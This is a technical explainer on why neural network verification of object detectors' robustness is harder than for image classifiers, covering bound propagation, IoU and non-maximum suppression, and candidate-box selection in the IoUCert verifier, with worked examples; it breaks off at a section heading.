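# Why the robustness of object detectors is harder to verify than that of image classifiers

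## What classifiers and object detectors output, and what a verifier computes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns one label, such as "dog" or "aeroplane", to a whole picture. An object detector also locates objects, returning a rectangle around each one with a label and a confidence score. Both can fail on an image that looks unchanged to a person, because a small alteration of the pixels can change the output. Testing many altered images can miss such failures. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues show a classifier that still labelled a handwritten eight correctly under a standard attack of 200 search steps with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found an alteration within the same size limit that made the classifier label the image a two.

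Neural network verification replaces such trials with a proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every permitted alteration at once. Most existing verifiers target classifiers. Detectors are harder to verify, and the first reason is that their outputs differ from those of classifiers.

A classifier outputs one raw score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. With twenty classes there are twenty scores, whatever the size of the image. A proof of robustness has to show that the correct class's score stays the highest.

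### One image through a detector

Anchor-based detectors, such as SSD and several versions of YOLO, start from a fixed set of reference rectangles, called anchor boxes, that cover the image in a regular pattern. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a version of the detector for images of 300 × 300 pixels that uses 8,732 anchor boxes of various sizes and shapes. For each box, the network outputs a score for each class and four offsets that shift and scale the box. With twenty object classes in the dataset, that is more than 200,000 numbers per image.

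The offsets are not yet coordinates. YOLOv2, from Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, shows the conversion well. It divides an image of 416 × 416 pixels into a grid of 13 × 13 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and predicts five boxes per cell, 845 in all. Write t₁ to t₄ for the four offsets of one box, and p and q for the width and height of its anchor box, measured in cells. The predicted rectangle then has

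centre x = column + σ(t₁), centre y = row + σ(t₂)

width = p · e^t₃, height = q · e^t₄

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the centre cannot leave its cell. Take the cell in column 6 and row 6 (counting from zero), an anchor box 3 cells wide and 2 high, and offsets of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. The centre lies at 6.5 cells in both directions, which is the middle of the image. The height stays at 2 cells, or 64 pixels. The width grows from 3 cells to 3 · e^0.2 ≈ 3.66, or about 117 pixels. Half the width and half the height on either side of the centre give the corners.

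Other detectors use different formulas, and *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) lists those for SSD, YOLOv2 and a version of YOLOv3. SSD moves the centre by a linear formula, and YOLOv3 squares σ to get the width. But all three apply some nonlinear function between the network's raw output and the rectangle, which makes it harder for a verifier to bound where the rectangle can go.

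Each box also carries a score between 0 and 1. In YOLOv2 it comes from a fifth raw number, again through σ, and Redmon and Farhadi train it to predict how well the box will fit the object. The measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. For boxes b and g,

IoU(b, g) = overlap / (area of b + area of g − overlap)

The subtraction keeps the shared area from being counted twice. Suppose the ground-truth box, the correct rectangle that a person has drawn, runs from corner (0, 0) to corner (3, 3), and the predicted box runs from (2, 2) to (5, 4). Their areas are 9 and 6, and they share only the unit square between (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the IoU is 1/(9 + 6 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with the same areas. A perfect match gives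 1, and boxes that do not overlap give 0. A common pass mark is 0.5, which a predicted box of exactly the right size reaches even when it sits a third of its width too far to one side.

At this point the detector has thousands of rectangles for an image that may contain one runway. Most have very low scores, and a threshold removes them; Liu and colleagues set it at 0.01. The survivors still include many near-copies, since neighbouring anchor boxes respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the copies. *FeatureNMS* (2020) gives the classical procedure:

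1. Sort the boxes by score.
2. Take the highest-scoring box that remains and compute its IoU with every box already kept.
3. Keep it if all these values lie below a threshold, commonly 0.5. Otherwise delete it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no boxes remain.

SSD runs this separately for each class, with a threshold of 0.45, and then returns at most 200 boxes.

The order of the scores therefore determines which boxes NMS keeps. Suppose box A scores 0.90, box B scores 0.88, and the two overlap with an IoU of 0.7. NMS keeps A and deletes B. If darkening the image slightly lowers A's score to 0.87 and leaves B's unchanged, NMS keeps B and deletes A. A score change of 0.03 has made the detector return a different box, which may fit the object much better or much worse, since a high score doesn't guarantee a good fit. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2019) notes that the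 top-scoring box may not be the best one and lists this as a weakness of this kind of NMS.

Brückner and colleagues avoid most of these complications by considering images with a single object, where they take the top-scoring box as the detector's only output. They argue that this loses no generality, because any sensible filtering step keeps the top-scoring box anyway. That seems slightly too strong, because a proof in the single-object setting doesn't rule out stray boxes. As their own case analysis allows, a detector that returns a correct box and a stray second one is wrong under ordinary filtering but can be right when only the top-scoring box counts.

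### The images a proof must cover

The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an image that the proof must cover. Verifiers work with several definitions of this set.

One standard choice is to limit the change in each pixel value separately. If the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the set contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than a limit ε. With ε = 0.01, a value of 0.50 can become anything from 0.49 to 0.51, whichever way its neighbours change. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 such values.

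A brightness change is far more restricted than pixel-wise noise. Cohen and colleagues define it as adding the same number α to every pixel value, so the set of possible images has one degree of freedom. If α can be anywhere between −ε and ε, every such image also belongs to the pixel-wise set with the same ε. A proof for the pixel-wise set therefore covers brightness too, but a proof for brightness covers almost none of the pixel-wise set. A detector can be robust to a large brightness change and still fail under much smaller pixel-wise noise, so a value of ε means little without the kind of change it limits.

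Neither change moves the object, so the ground-truth box stays where it is. Even the brightness set contains infinitely many images, because verifiers treat pixel values as real numbers.

### Bounds on a network of three neurons

A verifier computes with ranges of values because it cannot run the network on infinitely many images. Bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, then computes lower and upper limits for each value in the network, layer by layer. The result is a set of limits on every class score of a classifier, or on every score and offset of a detector.

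The simplest form is interval bound propagation, which carries nothing forward except the two limits. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate it with a toy network for steering an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x of an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the angle y of its approach, between 1 and 5. The output is a steering angle, and the property to prove is that this angle never exceeds 20. Two neurons, here h and k, sit between the inputs and the output:

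h = ReLU(2x + 3y), k = ReLU(x + y), output = h − k

ReLU, the most common of the simple functions that neurons apply to their weighted sums, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. In this example both sums are always positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.

The smallest h is 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and the largest is 2·6 + 3·5 = 27. Similarly, k lies between 5 and 11. These limits are exact. Interval arithmetic computes the output's lower limit as the smallest h minus the largest k, 11 − 11 = 0, and its upper limit as the largest h minus the smallest k, 27 − 5 = 22. The upper limit is above 20, so the proof fails.

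Yet the output can never be 22, because no single input gives both h = 27 and k = 5. The first requires x = 6 and y = 5, while the second requires x = 4 and y = 1. Since h − k = x + 2y, the output actually ranges from 6 to 16, and the property holds with room to spare. The bounds 0 and 22 are valid but loose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats h and k as if they could vary independently even though they depend on the same inputs.

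Gowal and colleagues write the calculation in a different form because it is quick to compute, and this form also shows where information is lost. It describes each range by its midpoint and half-width. The midpoints pass through a layer in the ordinary way, while the half-widths pass through the absolute values of the layer's weights. Here h has midpoint 19 and half-width 8, and k has midpoint 8 and half-width 3. The output's midpoint is 19 − 8 = 11, but its half-width is 8 + 3 = 11, because taking absolute values removes the minus sign. The true half-width is 5, because h and k rise and fall together and much of their movement cancels.

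The calculation is attractive because it takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. But each layer takes the previous layer's loose ranges as input, and Kern, Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, point out that such chains make the dependency problem worse, so it particularly affects deep networks. Gowal and colleagues found one way to avoid this, by training a network from the start to have tight interval bounds, but that doesn't help to verify a detector already trained in the usual way. All the detector's scores depend on the same pixels, so comparing two scores using their separate bounds runs into the same problem as subtracting k from h.

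Symbolic (or linear) bound propagation keeps more of the dependence between h and k. It stores each as a formula in the inputs, 2x + 3y for h and x + y for k, instead of as a lower and an upper bound. The verifier subtracts the formulas to get x + 2y before inserting the limits on x and y, which gives the exact range, 6 to 16. Wang and colleagues report that, across their own test networks, symbolic intervals cut the error in the output bounds by about 86% relative to plain interval arithmetic.

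The formulas stop being exact where a ReLU's input z may be either negative or positive. No straight line matches ReLU over such a range because it has a kink at 0, so the verifier has to enclose it between two lines. If z runs from l (below 0) to u (above 0), the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that the lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line equals 1 at z = 0, where ReLU equals 0. A large network may have thousands of such gaps, which add up.

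### Why there is a third verdict

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when the network is not. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval bound propagation is sound, because its limits always contain the true range, but it is not complete.

In the steering example, the verifier computes limits of 0 and 22, and the permitted maximum is 20. It has neither a proof that the property holds nor an input that violates it, and in this case no such input exists. For another network, the same limits might be exact and the property false. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases using the limits alone. Answering "robust" would be unsound in general, and answering "not robust" would be false here, so the verifier needs a third verdict, "unknown", which means that the proof attempt was inconclusive and does not indicate whether the network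 is safe.

Branch and bound is the usual way to resolve an "unknown". It splits the undecided problem into smaller pieces and computes new bounds on each. Suppose we split the range of the angle y at 3. For y between 1 and 3, h lies between 11 and 21 and k between 5 and 9, so the output lies between 2 and 16. For y between 3 and 5, h lies between 17 and 27 and k between 7 and 11, so the output lies between 6 and 20. The two pieces cover every input, so plain interval arithmetic now proves that the output never exceeds 20, which it could not prove over the whole range at once.

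Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, but with a quarter of a million pixel values it is usually better to split on the neurons. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin by which the network satisfies the property. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, one in which the neuron's input is at least 0 and one in which it is negative. In each, the ReLU is a straight line, so its gap vanishes and the bounds usually tighten. The verifier repeats the process on every subproblem whose bound is not yet positive. It proves the network robust once all the remaining subproblems have positive bounds, or shows that it is not robust by finding a single input that violates the property.

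Splitting makes a verifier complete, but it can take a long time. Each split may double the number of open pieces, so n undecided neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Shmuel and Katz note that the verification problem is NP-complete for networks built from functions such as ReLU, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Typical cases are much milder. For five small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, Ren and colleagues list search trees of between 163 and 2,535 nodes. Still, every node requires a new round of bound propagation, which takes far more computation on a large detector. Tools therefore run with a time limit, and even a complete verifier stops without a definite answer if it reaches that limit.

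The field's annual competition penalizes a wrong answer far more than it rewards a correct one. Under the 2026 rules, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

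Even a definite verdict is slightly uncertain, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while networks run in finite-precision arithmetic. Very close to a decision boundary, the verifier and the software that runs the network can disagree. The competition's organisers therefore rerun every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise another tool that claims a proof.

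## What must be proved for a class label and for a box

Suppose a classifier with k classes correctly labels an image as class c. Write X for the perturbation set and f₁(x), …, f_k(x) for the class scores on an altered image x. The classifier is robust on X exactly when

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in X and every class j other than c.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) calls these differences pairwise margins and states that the classification is robust if and only if the smallest margin, over all wrong classes and all altered images, is positive.

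Each of the k − 1 margins gives a separate claim. A verifier can prove in one run that "cat" never overtakes "dog" and in the next that "horse" never does. Proving this for every wrong class proves the whole property. A counterexample needs only one image and one wrong class whose score reaches that of the right class. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that the annual competition's file format describes counterexamples directly. A robustness query for a classifier therefore lists one condition per wrong class, and the network is robust if no permitted input satisfies any of them.

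### Bounding the difference between two scores

The obvious way to prove a margin positive is to bound each score separately. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a certificate that does this and succeeds if the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bound for every other class. The method is sound, but the bounds it gives on the margin can be looser than necessary, for the same reason that h − k looked too large in the steering example.

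Take a last layer that receives two values, u between 2 and 4 and v between 0 and 1, and computes

dog = 3u + v, cat = 2u + 2v.

The dog score lies between 6 and 13 and the cat score between 4 and 10. These separate bounds guarantee only that the margin, dog − cat, is at least 6 − 10 = −4. But the margin equals u − v, which is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the dog score is always higher.

Gowal and colleagues obtain the better bound by merging the subtraction into the last layer, so that interval arithmetic never handles the two scores separately. In practice the verifier subtracts one row of the layer's weights from another and treats the result as a network with a single output. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) does this and then carries the difference back through the earlier layers as a linear formula, until it depends only on the pixels. For pixel-wise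 changes of up to ε, the lower bound on the margin becomes

a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

where x₀ is the original image, a holds one coefficient per pixel value and d is a constant. Each pixel value can lower the margin by at most ε times the size of its coefficient, and the bound allows for all of them doing so at once.

All k − 1 claims can also be checked with one number. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) appends a layer that computes the differences and another that takes their minimum. With three classes and class 0 correct, the new output is min(y₀ − y₁, y₀ − y₂), and a positive lower bound on it proves robustness. If the correct class must lead by a margin m, the verifier subtracts m from each difference. In all these cases, the score that must be highest is fixed before verification starts.

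### The property for a top-scoring box

A detector has n boxes. On image x, box i has a score s_i(x), a predicted class and a rectangle b_i(x). The ground-truth box g has class c. In the single-object setting, the detector is robust on X when, for every x in X, the top-scoring box i satisfies

s_i(x) ≥ τ_score,

class of box i = c,

IoU(b_i(x), g) ≥ τ_IoU.

These conditions follow the definition of Brückner and colleagues but omit their threshold for the score of the predicted class, which would add one more inequality of the same kind.

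The negation is what a verifier searches for. The detector is not robust if there are an image x in X and a box i such that

s_i(x) ≥ s_j(x) for every other box j, and

s_i(x) < τ_score, or the class of box i is not c, or IoU(b_i(x), g) < τ_IoU.

An earlier formulation by Cohen and colleagues contains only the IoU test and numbers the boxes by score, so box 1 is always the top-scoring one. This keeps the formula short but hides the fact that the network output that counts as box 1 can change from one altered image to the next. Their experiments were unaffected because each network predicted the four coordinates of a single box.

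The score threshold is the easiest test to prove. It is enough to show that one box's score never drops below the threshold, because even if another box scores higher, that box passes too. The class test requires proving k − 1 margins within one box, much as in a classifier.

The IoU test is of a different kind, since the network does not compute the IoU at all. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, add layers that compute the area of the overlap and the area of the union. To avoid a division, which most verifiers don't support, they replace IoU > τ by the equivalent condition

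overlap − τ · union > 0.

The boxes in the earlier example have an overlap of 1 and a union of 14, so with a threshold of 0.5 they fail the condition, since 1 − 0.5 × 14 = −6. The new condition, which Elboher and colleagues call linear, is linear in the two areas. But each area is a width times a height, and the predicted box's width and height both depend on the image, so the nonlinearity has only moved to an earlier layer.

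Cohen and colleagues note that the IoU is neither convex nor concave, nor made of straight pieces. Sliding a box shows why. Take a box of exactly the right size and move it sideways by a fraction d of its width. The overlap is proportional to 1 − d and the union to 1 + d, so

IoU = (1 − d)/(1 + d).

This gives 1 at d = 0, 0.5 at d = 1/3 and 0.2 at d = 2/3. The middle value is below 0.6, the average of the outer two, so the function is not concave. Moving the box the other way gives the same values, so the 1 at d = 0 lies between two values of 0.5, and the function is not convex either. A verifier cannot fold such a function into the last layer the way it folds in a score difference.

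### Why the detector's property does not split into separate claims

The property can also be stated positively: for every altered image, each box either loses to another box or passes the tests. A verifier can't split this into two claims and prove each for every image, because some images may satisfy only the first condition and others only the second. If the property required both conditions, the verifier could prove them one at a time. Elboher and colleagues do this for a detector with one predicted box, checking its position and its class in separate queries and doubling the time limit until the answers determine whether the property holds.

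In an invented example of this effect, the brightness change α runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Box A always scores 0.80 and fits the object well. Box B scores 0.75 + α, and its IoU with the ground-truth box is 0.6 + 2α. Both boxes have the right class, and the IoU threshold is 0.5.

Box B has the top score when α is above 0.05, because its score then exceeds 0.80. When α is below −0.05, its IoU falls below 0.5, which makes it a bad box. The detector is still robust, because B's IoU is above 0.7 whenever B has the top score. For every α, B either lacks the top score or has an acceptable IoU, although neither condition holds for every α on its own. Separate ranges for B's score (0.65 to 0.85) and its IoU (0.4 to 0.8) can't establish this. The verifier has to track how score and position vary together, or split the range of α into pieces.

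The two properties can be set side by side as single numbers, leaving aside ties and values exactly at a threshold. Let r_i be the lead that the best rival has over box i, which is negative when box i is on top. Let q_i be the smallest amount by which box i passes its tests, which is negative when it fails one. For every x in X,

classifier: min over j ≠ c of (f_c − f_j) > 0

detector: min over i of max(r_i, q_i) > 0.

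The classifier's formula compares every score with one fixed score. The detector's has no fixed winner, and q_i contains the nonlinear IoU test.

If a classifier labels the original image correctly, any change in its top class is a failure. A change in a detector's highest-scoring box is a failure only if the new box overlaps the object too little. For example, if two neighbouring boxes have IoUs of 0.80 and 0.75 with the runway, both pass at a threshold of 0.5, so either can win. If the second box has an IoU of 0.45, a switch from the first to the second is a failure. Proving that one good box keeps the highest score under every allowed perturbation would be sufficient, but robustness doesn't require it, and the proof can fail even for a detector that never returns a bad box.

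Tying the property to a particular box avoids the ranking. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, counts a violation if a predicted box's score falls below a threshold or its class changes. This property neither implies the top-box property nor follows from it. When the chosen box's score falls below the threshold, a second good box may become the output, which violates only the *ROSAR* property. The chosen box can also keep its class and a score of 0.6 while a badly placed box rises to 0.9 and becomes the output, which violates only the top-box property. The competition's detector benchmark uses a third property, which requires that at least one box keep detecting the object.

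### How many boxes compete

Kaulen and colleagues describe that benchmark's reduced version of YOLOv2. It takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels but keeps the full model's 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes. For each box, it outputs 25 numbers: four offsets, a score and 20 class scores.

The YOLOv3-tiny models of Brückner and colleagues predict far fewer boxes. They use two grids, one with a cell for every 16 × 16 pixels and one with a cell for every 32 × 32, with three anchor boxes per cell. For a 64 × 64 pixel image, the grids have 4 × 4 and 2 × 2 cells, which makes 20 cells and 60 boxes. For a 128 × 128 pixel image, they have 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 cells, which makes 80 cells and 240 boxes.

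These numbers are not large compared with those for classifiers. The competition includes classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, and the smaller YOLOv3-tiny model has fewer boxes than either has classes. Every comparison that matters in a classifier involves the right class, but any box in a detector might be the winner, so the order of any two boxes might matter.

| Network | Competing outputs | Comparisons that can matter |
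|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 100 classes | 99 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 classes | 199 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 pixels | 60 boxes | 1,770 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 pixels | 240 boxes | 28,680 |
| YOLOv2 benchmark, 52 × 52 pixels | 845 boxes | 356,590 |

For the detectors, the last column counts all pairs of boxes, which is an upper limit on the comparisons needed. Many boxes lie over background and can never reach the IoU threshold, so the verifier has to show that none of them has the highest score on any altered image. It doesn't need to rank them among themselves, and one box with a reliably high score may outscore most of them.

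The gap can also be measured by writing out the negation in full. With 20 classes, the top-scoring box can fail in 21 ways: a low score, any of 19 wrong classes, or a poor IoU. Any of the 845 boxes could score highest, so there are 17,745 alternatives. Each combines 844 score comparisons with one failed test, which makes about 15 million inequalities in total, compared with 19 for a classifier with 20 classes.

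### Misdetection, misclassification and overdetection

The top-box property has a single verdict for several kinds of mistake. Elboher and colleagues separate them, with definitions that allow any number of objects:

- Misdetection: the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects, or some object has no returned box whose IoU with it reaches the threshold.
- Misclassification: the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects, or some object has no returned box that both reaches the threshold and has the right class.
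- Overdetection: the detector returns more boxes than there are objects, or some returned box matches no object in both position and class.

Every misdetection is therefore also a misclassification. In general, overdetection and misdetection can each occur without the other. Suppose an image shows one runway. If the detector returns a good box for the runway and another box over a taxiway, that is overdetection without misdetection. If it returns no boxes, that is misdetection without overdetection.

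With exactly one object and one returned box, the counts always agree and there is only one pair to compare. If the box misses the runway, it is an overdetection because it matches no object, and the runway is misdetected because no box matches it. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the two are then the same failure, and they use one query for both.

This is right for position, but their formula for overdetection also includes the class, which the step to a single query drops. Under the formula as written, a well-placed box with the wrong class is an overdetection but not a misdetection, so with one object and one box, overdetection coincides with misclassification rather than misdetection. The distinction disappears for the runway dataset, which has only one class, but remains for the ten digits and 43 traffic signs on which they also test their method.

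Their networks always return one box, whatever its score. In a detector with a score threshold, the top-scoring box may fall below the threshold, which leaves the object without a box and counts as a misdetection. For a detector that returns at most its top-scoring box, the top-box property therefore excludes all three failures on an image with one object.

### Replacing non-maximum suppression by the top-scoring box

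Brückner and colleagues justify the single-object setting by the premise that any sensible filter keeps the top-scoring box. If the filter's output is correct, meaning exactly one box and a good one, that box must be the top-scoring one, so keeping only the top-scoring box is also correct.

The premise about the filter holds for standard NMS. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes NMS by rules that its output must satisfy. Under one rule, NMS may delete a box above the threshold only if it keeps a heavily overlapping box of the same class with at least as high a score. Apart from ties, no such box exists for the top-scoring one, so NMS keeps it.

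The same rule also keeps false boxes. Suppose the box on the runway scores 0.90 and has an IoU of 0.80 with the ground-truth box, while a box over a distant taxiway scores 0.40. Brückner and colleagues set the score threshold of their SSD model at 0.15 and the NMS threshold at 0.5. The taxiway box scores above the threshold and overlaps no other box, so NMS keeps it, and the detector returns two boxes for one runway. This could happen on every image in the perturbation set without violating the top-box property.

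So correctness under NMS implies correctness with only the top-scoring box, but the converse fails. A "not robust" verdict for the top-scoring box therefore carries over to the detector with NMS, because NMS also returns that box if it is bad, alone or with others, and both outputs are empty if no box reaches the score threshold. A "robust" verdict carries over only if the verifier also shows that, on every altered image, each other box either stays below the score threshold or overlaps heavily with a kept box of the same class. Both boxes in that overlap can move as the image changes, whereas the ground-truth box stays fixed.

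The reverse holds if the only concern is that the object might disappear, as in Liu and colleagues' property, which requires at least one good box after NMS. A proof that the top-scoring box is good then carries over, because NMS keeps that box. A counterexample may not carry over, because a good box with a lower score can survive along with the bad one.

The proofs for the SSD model remain valid because Brückner and colleagues run the model with the same rule they verify, which returns only the highest-scoring box above the threshold. But that rule suits only images known to contain one object. If two runways are in view, the detector always returns too few boxes. Brückner and colleagues leave detection of several objects to future work.

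## How overlapping score bounds leave several candidate boxes

On a single image, a verifier can find the top-scoring box by running the detector and comparing the scores. Over a perturbation set, it has only a lower and an upper bound on each score, and different boxes may score highest on different images. It therefore has to list every box that might score highest before it can check whether the top-scoring box is good.

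### The selection rule

IoUCert, the verifier by Brückner and colleagues, builds this list of candidates in two passes over the boxes. The score of box i has lower bound l_i and upper bound u_i.

1. Find the highest lower limit among all the boxes, L*.
2. Keep box i as a candidate if u_i ≥ L*. Otherwise discard it.

The paper's example has two boxes, one with a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and the other with a score between 0.7 and 0.8. L* is 0.7, and both upper limits are above it, so both boxes are candidates. The verifier would discard a third box with a score between 0.2 and 0.65, because its upper limit is below 0.7.

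The proof that a discarded box can never win takes two lines. Let m be the box whose lower limit is L*. If u_i < L*, then for every image x in the perturbation set

s_i(x) ≤ u_i < L* ≤ s_m(x),

so box m outscores box i on every image. Box m doesn't have to win anywhere itself. It only has to beat box i everywhere.

The limits alone never justify discarding a box that the rule keeps. If u_i ≥ L*, box i has the top score, perhaps in a tie, when it takes its highest possible score and every other box takes its lowest, because none of those lowest scores is above L*. In the example, box 1 wins by 0.9 to 0.7 when its score is highest and box 2's is lowest, and box 2 wins by 0.8 to 0.5 in the reverse case. But here each score is assumed to vary independently between its limits, and the real network may never produce such a combination.

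The rule also takes little computation. For a detector with 845 boxes, it needs about 1,700 steps, far fewer than comparing every pair. It gives the same candidates for the raw outputs as for the scores σ computes from them, because σ never changes the order of two numbers. But the verifier must bound the same quantity that the detector uses to rank its boxes. Brückner and colleagues call this quantity the confidence score in their text and the class score in their pseudocode, and in some detectors these are different numbers.

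### Why ties count

The text and the pseudocode also differ on ties. In the text, a candidate's upper limit "exceeds" the highest lower limit, while the pseudocode uses ≥. The pseudocode is right. Suppose box A scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and box B between 0.4 and 0.7. If both score exactly 0.7 on some image, the detector may return B, for example because it breaks ties by taking the first box in its list. The rule in the text would have discarded B without checking it.

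A strict rule, which uses > instead of ≥, can discard every box. In single-precision arithmetic, σ rounds to exactly 1 for raw outputs above about 17. If two boxes have raw outputs between 18 and 25, both get a lower and an upper limit of 1. No upper limit exceeds 1, so there would be no candidates. The pseudocode starts the lowest IoU at 1 and reduces it as it examines each candidate. With no candidates, the value would stay at 1, and the IoU test would pass although the verifier had not examined any box. This can't happen with ≥, because the upper limit of box m is always at least L*.

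Rounding causes a related problem with near-ties. LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the leading tools compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic. If L* is 0.7, an upper limit of 0.6999999 is weak evidence that a box can never win. To be safe, a verifier could also keep boxes that fall short of L* by a tiny margin, though this would occasionally add an unnecessary candidate.

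### Candidates that can never win

Some boxes survive the rule although they never have the highest score. In a constructed example, t runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far an image is darkened or lightened. Two boxes score

s₁ = 0.8 + 0.1t, s₂ = 0.65 + 0.1t.

Suppose box 1 scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and box 2 between 0.55 and 0.75. The highest lower bound, L*, is 0.7, which is below box 2's upper bound of 0.75, so the rule keeps both boxes. But box 1 scores 0.15 higher than box 2 on every image. Box 2 could outscore box 1 only if the same image were light for box 2 and dark for box 1.

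The bounds on the separate scores are already exact in this example, so they cannot be tightened to remove box 2. The false candidate comes from the dependency problem, which the verifier can avoid by bounding the difference between the scores, as with a classifier's margins. Here s₁ − s₂ is 0.15 for every t, so the verifier can discard box 2.

For a classifier, that remedy is enough in principle. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which the wrong class always trails the correct one by at least 0.3, but interval arithmetic can only show that it leads by no more than 0.6.

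Even exact bounds on every difference between two boxes' scores can leave a detector with a false candidate. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with the same mathematics. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0.28 and 0.7, and a person chooses among six bets. Each bet's expected gain depends on p, much as each box's score depends on the brightness of the image. IoUCert's selection rule corresponds to what Troffaes calls "interval dominance", and the rule based on differences corresponds to "maximality".

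| Bet | Expected gain | Range | Kept by separate limits | Kept by differences | Best for some p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4p | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 + p | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | yes | no | no |

Bet 5 has the highest lower limit, 2.35, which rules out only bet 4. Comparing differences also rules out bet 6, because bet 1 always beats it by at least 0.02. Bet 5 is never the best choice either, because bet 2 beats it when p is below 0.4125 and bet 3 beats it when p is above 0.35. But no single bet beats it over the whole range, so pairwise comparisons over that range can't rule it out. They can if the range is split at p = 0.38, since bet 2 beats bet 5 throughout the lower part and bet 3 beats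 it throughout the upper part.

A false candidate does harm only if its box fits the object badly, or if the verifier can't prove that it fits well. If box 2 in the brightness example were a near-copy of box 1, keeping it would only add one more IoU calculation, but if it lay over a taxiway, it could block a proof that would otherwise succeed.

### The cost of comparing differences

Verifiers can bound the difference between two scores with the methods they already use for a classifier's margins. Luna, LeCates and Wu's tool, takes a matrix with one row for each quantity to bound, which can be a single score or the difference between two.

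The amount of computation depends on the number of rows, because the verifier carries a separate linear formula back to the pixels for each one. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) show that the table of coefficients at each layer has one row per output quantity and one column per value in that layer. They report that earlier methods of this kind could not be used for training on Tiny ImageNet because its 200 classes were too many. Training requires more of this computation than verification does, because it needs new bounds at every step.

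For the competition's YOLOv2 benchmark, the verifier needs 845 rows for the 845 scores and 356,590 rows, or 422 times as many, for all pairs of scores. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, so under pixel-wise changes the 845 rows take up about 27 megabytes at the input layer in single precision, and the rows for all pairs about 11.6 gigabytes. The verifier keeps one such table for lower limits and one for upper limits, so the pairs take up about 23 gigabytes for a single layer of a single problem. The graphics card that Brückner and colleagues used has 32 gigabytes of memory. The verifier could save memory by processing the rows in batches, but that wouldn't reduce the computation.

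Most of those comparisons are unnecessary, because the verifier can apply the faster rule first and then bound differences only among the boxes that remain. If 12 boxes remain, there are 66 pairs, fewer than the 99 margins of a classifier with 100 classes. Comparing each remaining box only with box m, which supplies L*, takes only 11 comparisons. This is sound, but it can keep a box that a comparison with some other box would remove. In the betting example, bet 5 supplies L*, but only the comparison with bet 1 removes bet 6. Comparing bet 6 with bet 5 doesn't remove it, because bet 6 is better when p is above about 0.6.

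Brückner and colleagues bound each raw output of the network separately instead of bounding differences. Their detection layer receives only these lower and upper limits and calculates everything else from them. Backward propagation computes the limits using formulas for how each output depends on the pixels, but those formulas are no longer available when the layer compares two boxes. IoUCert would therefore keep box 2 in the brightness example. The paper doesn't report how many candidates there were or how many of them could really win, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. A second filter based on differences looks worthwhile for detectors with many boxes, but whether it would save time depends on those numbers.

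### When splitting removes a false candidate

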